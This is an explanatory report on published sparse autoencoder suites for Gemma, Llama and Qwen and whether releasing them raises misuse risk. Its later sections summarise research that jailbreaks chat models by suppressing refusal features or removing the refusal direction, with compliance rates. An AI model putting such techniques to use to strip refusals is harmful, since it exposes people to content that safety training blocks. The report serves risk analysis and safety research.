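# Open sparse autoencoder suites for Gemma, Llama and Qwen as evidence on the risk of releasing interpretability artifacts

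## What a sparse autoencoder suite contains and what is needed to use it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can recognise, called features. One feature may respond to French text, another to legal language, another to requests for something dangerous. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Since 2024 several groups have trained SAEs on many layers of the same model and published the whole collection, called a suite, for anyone to download. The best-known suites cover Gemma, Llama and Qwen, which are models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, the numbers set during training.

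The publishers hope that outside researchers will use the suites to study why models invent facts, reason badly or can be jailbroken, meaning that a safety-trained model can be made to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The same tools could help people who want a model to misbehave. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists both detecting jailbreaks and finding new ones to test models among the problems its suite may help to solve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls interpretability techniques inherently dual-use. The open releases offer evidence on how serious that danger is, and some indication of what would happen if developers published suites for closed models, whose weights they keep secret.

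### Activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, for instance, each of the 48 layers computes an activation of 2,048 numbers per token.

Researchers can attach an SAE at different points within a layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used three points in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The first two are the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's numbers separately. The third is the residual stream, the running sum to which both parts add their output and which carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope suites cover only the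 residual stream.

SAEs rest on the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across all 2,048 numbers in an activation. The activation for a given token is then roughly the sum of a few directions, one for each concept that matters at that point in the text. Because few concepts matter at once, the model has room for far more directions than the activation has numbers. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a hypothesis that holds in some settings and fails in others, and they point out that tools built on it inherit its limits.

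### The sparse autoencoder step by step

An SAE converts an activation into feature strengths and then converts those strengths back into an approximation of the same activation. Two formulas describe the whole operation:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The table defines the symbols. Its last column gives their sizes in the widest suite that *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

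| Symbol | Meaning | Size for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| x | the activation that goes into the SAE | 2,048 numbers |
| W_enc | the encoder's weights, one row per feature | 131,072 × 2,048 |
| b_enc | the encoder's bias, a fixed offset to each feature's score | 131,072 |
| σ | the sparsity rule, which sets most scores to zero | nothing stored |
| f(x), or f | the strength of every feature for this activation | 131,072, of which 100 are not zero |
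| W_dec | the decoder's weights, one column per feature; column i is the direction d_i of feature i | 2,048 × 131,072 |
| b_dec | the decoder's bias, a fixed list added to every output | 2,048 |
| x̂ | the reconstruction, the SAE's approximation of x | 2,048 |

The encoder first computes a score for each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's row of W_enc and adding the offset. Each row works like a template, and the score is high when the activation fits it. At this stage all 131,072 features have a score.

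The sparsity rule then removes nearly all of these scores. Under TopK, the rule in Qwen-Scope, the SAE keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero. Under JumpReLU, the rule in both Gemma suites, each feature has its own threshold, learned in training, and the SAE keeps scores above their thresholds unchanged and sets those below to zero. Suppose four features score 0.3, 2.0, 0.9 and 1.4. TopK with K = 2 keeps 2.0 and 1.4. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.6 keeps 2.0 and 0.9, because 1.4 is below the fourth feature's threshold. The number of active features is therefore the same for every token under TopK but varies under JumpReLU.

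Finally, the decoder multiplies each surviving strength by the direction of its feature, sums the results, and adds b_dec. The columns of W_dec are these feature directions, and together they form the dictionary.

Training adjusts all these numbers so that the reconstruction comes close to the original while few features are active. For JumpReLU SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

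where the first term is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of features that are not zero, and λ sets how heavily each active feature counts against the SAE. TopK needs no such penalty, since K fixes the number in advance.

SAE training does not specify which concepts to find, so the resulting features have no labels. Usually, a program then collects passages on which a feature is strongly active, and a second language model summarises what they have in common. The label is a guess from these examples, and the features themselves have known faults. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate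 on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. A person who finds a feature with a promising label, whether for good or bad purposes, therefore cannot assume that it covers the whole concept.

The reconstruction is never exact. *REINS SAE*, a model card for SAEs on two small Qwen3.5 models, reports an average normalised error of 9.5 per cent for one and 11.0 per cent for the other. A more practical test replaces x with x̂ while the model runs and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found that this substitution consistently worsened predictions more at the residual stream than at the other two points, probably because everything that later layers receive passes through it.

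### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but is trained to predict the output of a layer's MLP from the activation just before it. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the MLP's actual output and ŷ is the transcoder's, again with few features active. Because it approximates a step of the model's computation instead of describing the model's state at one point, a transcoder is better suited than an SAE to tracing how one feature gives rise to another.

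A cross-layer transcoder extends a transcoder to many layers, so that a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder similarly extends an SAE, using one shared set of features to describe the activations of several layers or several models.

Transcoders imitate computation, but even a large set of them is not a copy of the model. Researchers build replacement models in which cross-layer transcoders stand in for every MLP, but these keep the original model's attention layers. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on an 18-layer model in which the full replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Added corrections can make the match exact for a single prompt, but they come from running the original model on that prompt.

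### Reading a feature and writing a feature

There are two things that one can do with a feature while a model runs. One can read it: pass text through the model, take the activation at the right layer, apply the encoder, and look at the feature's strength. This turns the feature into a detector for its concept. One can also write it, by adding its direction to the activation before the next layer continues:

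x′ = x + α d_i

Here x′ is the altered activation and α is the strength of the change. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. This method, called steering, does not change the weights, so the model returns to normal as soon as the additions stop. Steering also adds to the original activation rather than replacing it, which avoids the damage an imperfect reconstruction would cause.

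The Qwen Team demonstrate both reading and writing on one fault, in which a Qwen3 model drifted into Chinese halfway through its answer to an English prompt. To read the model's features, the team ranked them by their strength on the faulty answer and found a feature for Chinese text near the top. To write, they suppressed that feature while the model generated the answer again, and the answer stayed in English. In a second case, they strengthened a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. The team picked both cases as illustrations, so the cases show that steering can work but not how often it does.

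Researchers can also steer a model without an SAE, using a direction they get by averaging the model's activations on each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. The best-known result of this method is the refusal direction, a single direction that strongly influences whether a model refuses. A suite adds a large ready-made stock of directions, including ones for concepts that nobody thought to look for.

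Reading and writing both require access to the activations of a running model. The encoder accepts only activations, and the decoder outputs another list of 2,048 numbers rather than text. In the usage instructions that Qwen published with the suite, the example program loads the complete base model, runs a sentence through it and captures the activation before applying the encoder. The *REINS SAE* card states that its files are not standalone language models and contain no weights of the base model.

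Someone who has a suite but no model can still inspect the dictionary, measure how similar its directions are to each other, and read any labels and example texts the publisher provides. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features, offers roughly this for Qwen3.5-27B. Visitors can browse stored features but cannot test their own sentences, because the site does not run that model. Users would not need to hold the weights themselves if a host ran the model and let them read or steer features through a web page, but the host would decide how much access they had.

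These requirements are a small obstacle for an open-weight model, because users can download the model too. An ordinary paid service for a closed model returns text, while the activations stay on the developer's machines.

### How large a suite is

A suite can be nearly as large as the model it describes, or larger. In the Qwen example, the encoder for one layer has 131,072 × 2,048 weights, or about 268 million, and the decoder has the same number. With biases, each SAE has about 537 million parameters. The suite has one SAE for each of the 48 layers, for a total of 25.8 billion parameters and about 6.3 million features. Qwen lists the model itself at 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for any one token, so the suite has about 85 per cent as many parameters as the model. For Qwen3.5-27B, which has more layers and longer activations, the same calculation gives about 54 billion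 parameters, twice the size of the model.

The suite's parameters store directions and the templates for detecting them, but the computation that turns a question into an answer stays in the model's weights. The suite's size therefore doesn't show that it holds most of what the model can do. Size is also a poor guide to danger, because a single steering vector for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with 2,048 numbers or about one twelve-millionth of the suite, may be all an attacker needs.

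Published suites matter to researchers because training one takes so much computing power. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 per cent of the computing power that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Few university groups could repeat that. Most of that computing went into covering every layer at several sizes and levels of sparsity. The same team report that eight TPUv3 chips, an older type of Google processor, needed 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,072 features. At that speed, training on the 8 billion tokens they used for SAEs of this width takes about a day, not counting the work of collecting the activations. A person who wants an SAE for one layer of one open model can therefore train it without waiting for a release, and a published suite mainly saves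 that person time and trouble.

### Artifact risk and marginal risk

Here, an artifact is anything derived from a model's internals and released separately from its weights, such as a suite, a feature label or a steering vector. Artifact risk is the harm that releasing an artifact makes possible or easier. Papers that accompany such releases discuss this risk in only a few lines. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes its SAEs as artifacts of small and medium-sized models with "no demonstrated dual-use risk". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) mentions that interpretability tools could help people reverse-engineer proprietary models, but says its own method does not increase this risk. These positions are compatible, because the first paper's claim that no risk has been demonstrated does not rule out the risk described in the second.

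Marginal risk is the narrower idea of the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) popularised the term in the debate over open-weight models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask analysts to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and only then present evidence of what the release adds. They also ask analysts to consider how easily defenders could respond and to state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend the same comparison with existing tools and note that most evaluations still do not make it systematically.

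The risk of releasing a suite for an open-weight model depends on how much more harm a person can do with the model and the suite than with the model alone. The harm possible with the model alone is already large. Tse and colleagues observe that a few steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can often undo the methods that make a model refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. An attack that uses published features may therefore succeed but add almost nothing to the harm a person could already do.

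A newer method can add marginal risk even when an older one already achieves the same result. Photoshop had for years made it possible to create sexualised images of real people without their consent, yet Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, because a fine-tuned model lets people with no skill make such images. The marginal risk of SAE suites likewise depends on whether features make an attack cheaper, more reliable or easier for beginners than the alternatives do. The comparison is different for a closed model, because outsiders start without the weights and cannot fine-tune them freely.

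Four kinds of misuse come into question, and each has its own alternative to beat:

- Jailbreaking with features means steering a model away from refusal, or using what the features reveal to write more effective prompts. The obvious rivals are fine-tuning and the refusal direction, neither of which needs an SAE.
- Editing is a lasting change to the weights, for example to remove a safeguard or to plant false information. Barez and colleagues warn that established editing methods, which work without SAEs, can already insert misinformation as readily as they correct errors.
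- Distillation is the training of one model to reproduce the abilities of another. People usually do this with the stronger model's answers, so a suite would have to make the copy better or cheaper than answers alone can.
- Capability extraction means bringing out knowledge or skill that a model has but does not show in normal use. This includes knowledge that developers have tried to remove by unlearning, that is, by editing the model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide such knowledge rather than delete it, and that a little fine-tuning on unrelated examples has been enough to bring it back.

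## What developers released, on what terms, and what they said about risk

The main evidence on published suites comes from five releases between July 2024 and April 2026. Each came with a technical paper, an announcement, or a model card (the page that describes a set of files on a hosting site such as Hugging Face). These documents record what the developers released, what they allow people to do with it, and any views they gave on misuse.

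### The five main releases

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues hoped it would make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. In October 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a suite for Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 dictionaries, in two widths at each of four points in all 32 layers. A quarter of them are transcoders.

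In January 2025, Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, published only one SAE for each of two Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, in December 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in April 2026.

| Release | Date | Models | Layers covered | Number of SAEs | Licence | Stated safeguards |
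|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | More than 400 in the main release, over 2,000 with all variants | CC-BY-4.0 | None |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 256, including transcoders | Apache-2.0 | None |
| Goodfire's SAEs | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One in each model | 2 | Llama 3.3 Community License (70B) | Harmful features removed; safety researchers can ask for them |
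| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | At least 12 per layer, plus transcoders | CC-BY-4.0 | None |
| Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 544, in 14 sets | Qwen's own licence | Ban on harmful content and on some interference with models |

M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. The total for Qwen-Scope counts two SAEs per layer, using the layer counts Qwen lists for each model.

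The releases took very different amounts of resources to produce. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Google believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Alibaba Cloud reports training the Qwen-Scope SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens, while the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope each used between 4 and 16 billion. The two companies measured quality in different ways, so their results don't rule out a loss of quality from using less data. But a developer evidently can produce a usable suite with much less data than Google used, which lowers the marginal risk of publishing one.

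The releases also differ in which version of the model they cover. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The refusals that a jailbreak has to overcome are mostly in this second version, the chat model. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope mainly cover base models, but both teams found that their SAEs carry over to chat models, so this may not limit their use for attacks. The Gemma Scope paper (Lieberum et al.) reports that base-model SAEs disturbed the 9B chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on that chat model did. The Llama Scope paper (He et al.) reports that replacing the activations at one middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction raised prediction error by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. It warns that the second figure may be smaller because chat text is more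 forgiving, not because the SAE fits the chat model better.

Later releases include SAEs for chat models. Goodfire trained its 70B SAE on the chat version of Llama 3.3. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents the focus on chat models as one of the main improvements over the first suite. Every SAE for a base model in the new suite has a counterpart adjusted to the chat model. Only one of the seven models in Qwen-Scope is a chat model, but Qwen tells users that SAEs from base models are reasonable to use on post-trained versions of those models in most situations.

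### Licences

Most of the terms are permissive. Google released both of its suites under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone use, change and resell the files if they credit the source. The Fudan group, which publishes as OpenMOSS, lists *Llama-Scope* on Hugging Face under Apache-2.0, which is similarly open. Neither licence restricts what people can use the files for.

A person who wants to steer a model also needs the model itself, which has its own terms. Lieberum and colleagues note that Gemma 2 has a separate, custom licence, so the suite's generous terms do not apply to the model. Goodfire made users of its 70B SAE accept Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, which avoided a second set of terms. Alibaba applies a Qwen licence to its SAEs and adds a ban, discussed below.

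### Later suites and the strongest open models

Many more SAEs have since appeared, often from individual researchers. By mid-2026 Neuronpedia listed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, two sizes of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also listed a second suite from the Fudan group, for a Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's answers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presented SAEs for the chat versions of three small Qwen3 models; Qwen-Scope mostly leaves out chat versions. The SAEs behind *REINS SAE* come from a paper on making models refuse more reliably, so researchers published them for a defensive purpose.

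Outsiders can train SAEs for any open-weight model, so the model's developer no longer controls whether SAEs for it are released. If Alibaba had judged Qwen-Scope too dangerous to publish, Qwen3 users would still have had other SAEs.

However, the suites lag behind the strongest open models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses roughly 104 billion of them for each token, according to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter on AI engineering. Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the table, for which Goodfire published an SAE at a single layer. There appears to be no public suite for a model of Kimi K3's size. The reason is probably expense rather than a lack of method, since Goodfire describes collecting 3 billion activations from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in one night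 and steering that model while it reasoned. Google trained each of the narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope on only slightly more activations, 4 billion.

The developers' statements about risk therefore apply to models that were small or mid-sized when the suites came out and are now far behind the best open models.

### Goodfire's filter

Four developers made the five releases, and only Goodfire reported removing features beforehand. It had two products to protect, the SAE files and Ember, a hosted service that let customers read and steer Llama's features without running the model themselves.

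According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, a post from late 2024, the company removed about 30 per cent of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5 per cent of those in its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, which never activate, so they are upper limits on the share that Goodfire considered harmful. The true share could be much lower. Dead features are common enough to matter. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues regarded a dictionary as satisfactory when around 10 per cent of its features stayed inactive over 100,000 tokens. The gap between Goodfire's two figures might reflect only a difference in dead features.

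Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. Goodfire traces them to its training text, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots, some of them unpleasant. Google also used this collection. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from it and one other dataset, let Gemma answer them, and used the results to adjust their chat-model SAEs. Their paper does not mention removing any features. The two developers therefore appear to have made opposite choices about what to publish, and neither offers evidence that its choice affected safety.

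Goodfire believed that some research needs the unfiltered SAEs, so it invited safety researchers to request them by email. In doing so, it conceded that filtering removes useful features. A feature that responds to descriptions of violent crime could help someone steer a model towards such descriptions, but it could also help a defender notice them, and deleting the feature prevents both uses.

McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three further measures for the hosted service. The company removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, monitored and filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs, and evaluated each request for the removed features. Only the removal of features has any effect once someone has downloaded an SAE, because a person who runs Llama and the SAE on their own computer sends nothing through Goodfire's filters.

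Removing features may not achieve much by itself. As the previous section explained, one feature seldom covers a whole concept, so deleting the features with alarming labels may leave others that carry part of the same meaning. An attacker who wants to suppress refusals needs a feature for refusing, which a filter aimed at violent or explicit content may well keep. A determined person can also train a new SAE with nothing removed, since both the model and the training conversations are public. The next section describes what researchers found when they later tried jailbreaking with the filtered SAE.

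### Goodfire's capability argument

Goodfire also said it did not believe that open SAEs for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affected "risks such as biorisks or persuasion", because the models themselves did not seem capable enough. Biorisk here means help with making biological weapons, and persuasion means large-scale manipulation of people's opinions.

The reasoning is that steering can only bring out abilities a model already has. If Llama 3.3 70B lacks the knowledge to help someone build a weapon, no published feature will supply it, even if steering removes every refusal. The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on how well steering works.

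This argument applies only to harms that require a highly capable model, not to those a mediocre model can already cause, such as the graphic criminal content that Goodfire's own filter was meant to remove. It also relies on an impression of what the models could do. Goodfire wrote that the base model "does not seem sufficiently capable", but cited no test of biological knowledge or persuasive ability. The argument also covers only the models current at the time. Goodfire promised to monitor these risks as its work grew and to develop safety evaluations as the foundation of a Responsible Scaling Plan, a set of commitments that ties stronger precautions to stronger capabilities. The documents that accompany the Llama SAEs do not include results from any such evaluation.

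Goodfire argued that the total harm the model could do was small, whatever tools people used. This also differs from an argument about marginal risk, which would compare the release with fine-tuning or the refusal direction. Goodfire made no such comparison, but a developer would need one for a model capable of serious damage, because Goodfire's argument would no longer apply. The section on closed models covers whether the claim about capability still holds for newer models.

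In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to the post saying it had retired the demo and API for its SAEs. The notice gives no reason, so it is not evidence that anyone misused the service or that Goodfire changed its mind about the risk. The retirement also removed the input and output filters and Goodfire's own source of feature labels, since the model card had referred users to Ember for them. Goodfire cannot recall SAE files that people have already downloaded, and Neuronpedia still listed Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in mid-2026.

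### Qwen-Scope's ban

Alibaba relied on a prohibition and does not mention removing anything. In a short statement on social impact at the end of the Qwen-Scope paper, the Qwen team admits that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". None of the other three developers admits this. The team urges people not to use the suite, or Qwen models generally, in ways that violate human ethical values.

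The statement then bars people from using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research. It also bars producing and spreading harmful information that violates public order, good morals and socialist core values, such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the suite and bears the legal liability. Qwen repeats the ban on the model card under the heading "Caution", where people who download the files without reading the paper can see it. Alibaba Cloud left the ban out of its announcement, which advertises targeted control over what a model produces.

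Steering a model is interference in the ordinary sense of the word, yet the paper recommends steering to developers as a practical tool. Read strictly, the ban on interference would forbid a company from using Qwen-Scope to stop its commercial chatbot from drifting into Chinese, which is one of the applications the team demonstrates. The team presumably means harmful interference but does not say so. It is also unclear whether the exception for scientific research covers producing harmful content, which a researcher would have to do to measure how well features work as a jailbreak. Alibaba reserves the right of final interpretation, so such a researcher would depend on its goodwill. The list of examples is not exhaustive, but it includes only offensive material and does not mention weapons or hacking, the harms that dominate the debate over open-weight models elsewhere.

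The larger problem is enforcing the ban. Alibaba can withdraw permission, but it cannot see what someone does with Qwen-Scope on a private computer, and withdrawing permission does not delete the files. The ban may deter companies and universities, which have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them, but it offers little protection against someone who already intends to break the law. It is still evidence that Alibaba thought misuse of a major suite plausible enough to prohibit and released the suite anyway.

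### Jailbreaks as a research topic

Google's documents contain no filter or ban. The two announcements do not discuss misuse, but they do discuss jailbreaks as something for researchers to study. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed finding new jailbreaks as an open problem that the first Gemma Scope suite could help with, directly after detecting and fixing jailbreaks. McDougall and colleagues keep this item in their list for Gemma Scope 2 and also ask how jailbreaks succeed or fail. In the Gemma Scope 2 announcement, Google includes refusal mechanisms among the behaviours that the new chat-model tools can help analyse, and credits the first suite with enabling research on identifying a model's secrets.

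Google reasonably presents all of this as safety work. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses before others do, requires looking for new jailbreaks, because developers cannot fix weaknesses that nobody has found. But an attacker would use the same methods. A tool for studying how refusal works may help someone disable it, and a technique for finding hidden knowledge in a model can bring out knowledge that its developers tried to suppress.

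Google's researchers thought features might be useful for finding jailbreaks, but neither paper shows that they are. Both list the idea among open problems and cite earlier work on red-teaming, but they give no result obtained with an SAE. The team may also have had modest expectations for SAEs by then, since Google DeepMind says in its Gemma Scope 2 post that it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. If the team doubted that SAEs were useful to researchers, it had less reason to worry that they would be useful to attackers.

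### Tests before release

None of the papers, announcements and model cards for the five releases reports a misuse test of the following kind, which would be simple in outline. Developers would give a chat model a set of harmful requests and record the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. They would then repeat the measurement with features from the suite, and again with fine-tuning or the refusal direction, to see whether the suite adds anything.

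The developers mostly report checks on the quality of their SAEs rather than on risk. Lieberum and colleagues measured how faithfully their SAEs reconstruct activations, and how this varies with an SAE's width, the position of a token and the type of text. McDougall and colleagues made similar measurements and had a language model judge how easy the features are to interpret. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 features for clarity, and checked some by hand. About 10 per cent had no recognisable meaning. In one case study, they mapped how close together a group of features for wars, pandemics and other threats to humanity lie. They did not examine risk in this study or steer the model with any of these features.

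Goodfire and Alibaba also tested steering. Goodfire asked Llama to talk like a pirate or to sound melancholy or anxious, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score the answers. In one example, Goodfire asked about the Andromeda Galaxy and gradually strengthened the pirate feature. At first, the answer took on the pirate style and most of its facts were still right. With more steering, it became less accurate until every factual claim was wrong, yet Claude still gave it a high score. The example is harmless, but it matters for the study of misuse. If steering reduces accuracy in the same way on dangerous topics, a steered model may comply with a request but give useless instructions, and automatic scoring that checks only for compliance will overstate the harm.

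The Qwen team had a related experience when they tried to use steering to generate better answers for a model to learn from. They gave up because steering could not produce correct solutions to problems that need several exact steps, and it sometimes made the text less fluent. They then used it to generate bad answers, in which the model repeats itself endlessly, so that the model could learn to avoid them. This worked well, and the team remark that undesirable behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour. This is the closest the release documents come to a finding about misuse. It suggests that features may be convenient for making a model malfunction, but that steering may hinder someone who wants competent help with a difficult and dangerous task. However, endless repetition is a crude fault, and the team did not test whether the same holds for refusal.

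Alibaba's other safety experiments concern defence, such as using features to recognise toxic text and choose examples for safety training. Goodfire's McGrath cites a red-teaming collaboration with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, as a demonstration that feature steering can expose vulnerabilities. The page gives no success rates or comparisons with other methods, and Goodfire does not cite the work as a reason for or against publishing the SAEs.

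Developers may have run other tests without publishing the results. A company that found a serious danger would have had reason not to describe it, but also reason not to release the suite. The documents do show that all the developers who released suites considered the benefits worth the risk. Google made that judgement twice, the second time for a much larger suite and after nearly seventeen months' experience with the first. The developers' judgement deserves some weight because they know their tools best, but they were not neutral. Google wanted researchers to choose Gemma, Goodfire was selling a service built on its SAEs, and Alibaba presented its suite as a reason to develop with Qwen.

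Google and the Fudan group did not discuss misuse in their release documents. They may have thought it negligible for models whose weights were already public, or they may not have considered it, and the documents don't settle which. The two developers who addressed the subject offered an opinion about capability and an admission about safeguards, but neither quantified the risk. Estimates of how much published features raise the harmful compliance rate have to come from experiments outside these documents.

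## Experiments on jailbreaking with published features

Outside researchers have tried to jailbreak chat models by changing features from published SAEs, and each experiment weakened refusal to some degree. The results are most informative about marginal risk where the researchers also tried a method that needs only the model's weights.

### The refusal direction

Jailbreaks that use published features are usually compared with the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues published the paper in June 2024, the month before Google released Gemma Scope, the first big suite. They found the direction by contrasting a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from the activations made chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

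This method of switching off refusal needs only the model's weights, two lists of requests and little computing power. It was already public when each suite discussed here was released.

### Suppressing refusal features in Gemma and Llama

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to look for the features behind refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They suppressed a small set of features while the models answered 100 harmful requests from each of three public benchmarks. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. Suppressing the right features weakened refusal in both models.

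The team treats the refusal direction as the upper bound and describes feature-based methods as attempts to approximate it. Their best method depends on the refusal direction, because its search starts from the features that most resemble it. An attacker who could follow this method would therefore already have the refusal direction and could use that instead. Of the four ways of choosing features that the team tried, only one did not use the refusal direction, and it often picked irrelevant features. On Gemma, suppressing those features cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.2 to 23.2 per cent.

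Features might still have an advantage if they did less damage to the model's other abilities, since those abilities make a jailbroken model more useful to an attacker. Yeo and colleagues measured this damage on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, unchanged model | Refusal direction removed | Refusal features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
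| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| ARC | Gemma 2 2B | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| ARC | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

On ARC, Gemma kept 3.5 points more accuracy with the features than with the refusal direction, but Llama lost 3.5 points more. The features also did better on Gemma and worse on Llama in the team's measures of how well the models predict ordinary text. Any advantage the features had on the small Gemma model disappeared on Llama, which is larger, more capable and more likely to be the model an attacker would want.

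The SAEs did add an account of how refusal works. The team distinguished features for recognising harm, which differ between kinds of harmful request, from a small group of features for refusing, which all kinds share. Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, whereas suppressing random features cut it by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. The team also studied other people's jailbreak prompts. When such a prompt succeeded, the refusal features were 73 per cent weaker in Gemma and 40 per cent weaker in Llama than on a plainly worded version of the same request. When the prompt failed, the differences were only 18 and 10 per cent.

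In principle, an attacker could use this knowledge to write better jailbreak prompts, which, unlike steering, also work on models whose activations the attacker cannot access. Yeo and colleagues analysed existing prompts but did not try to write new ones, and the other experiments described below do not test this route to misuse either.

In a section on societal risks, Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows someone can undo refusal by intervening on a small set of features. They reply that Arditi and colleagues had already documented a similar weakness, and that developers need this knowledge to build models that are robust without being oversensitive. The first reply is an argument about marginal risk, which none of the suite developers made when they released their suites. The team's results support it, since the features did not outperform the older method.

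### The follow-up at AAAI

Much the same team presented a larger study, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), at the AI conference AAAI 2026. They used 861 harmful requests to search for features whose removal makes the same two models comply. With these features removed, Gemma complied with 33 per cent of the requests and Llama with 70 per cent. For the unmodified models, the paper gives figures of 4 for Gemma and 71 for Llama. These are probably numbers of requests, which would make the starting rates about 0.5 and 8 per cent.

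A control experiment showed that the selected features are connected to refusal. After an equal number of randomly chosen active features were removed, Llama still refused every time and Gemma complied in only 5 cases.

This is still not evidence that the SAEs helped an attacker. The search again begins with the refusal direction, and the paper gives no success rate for that direction alone, so there is no baseline for the 70 per cent. For comparison, the team adapted an earlier method that picks features by how widely they are active across a request, without using the refusal direction. Its best success rates were 10 per cent on Gemma and 7 per cent on Llama. If the figure of 71 is a count, the Llama rate is no better than that of the unmodified model.

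Prakash and colleagues' SAE method also took more computation than removing the refusal direction. They searched for features separately for each request, which they list as a limitation because it requires thousands of model runs. The refusal direction, once found, applies to every request. They report that removing SAE features damaged the models' general text prediction slightly more than removing the direction did, because the features carry other information besides refusal.

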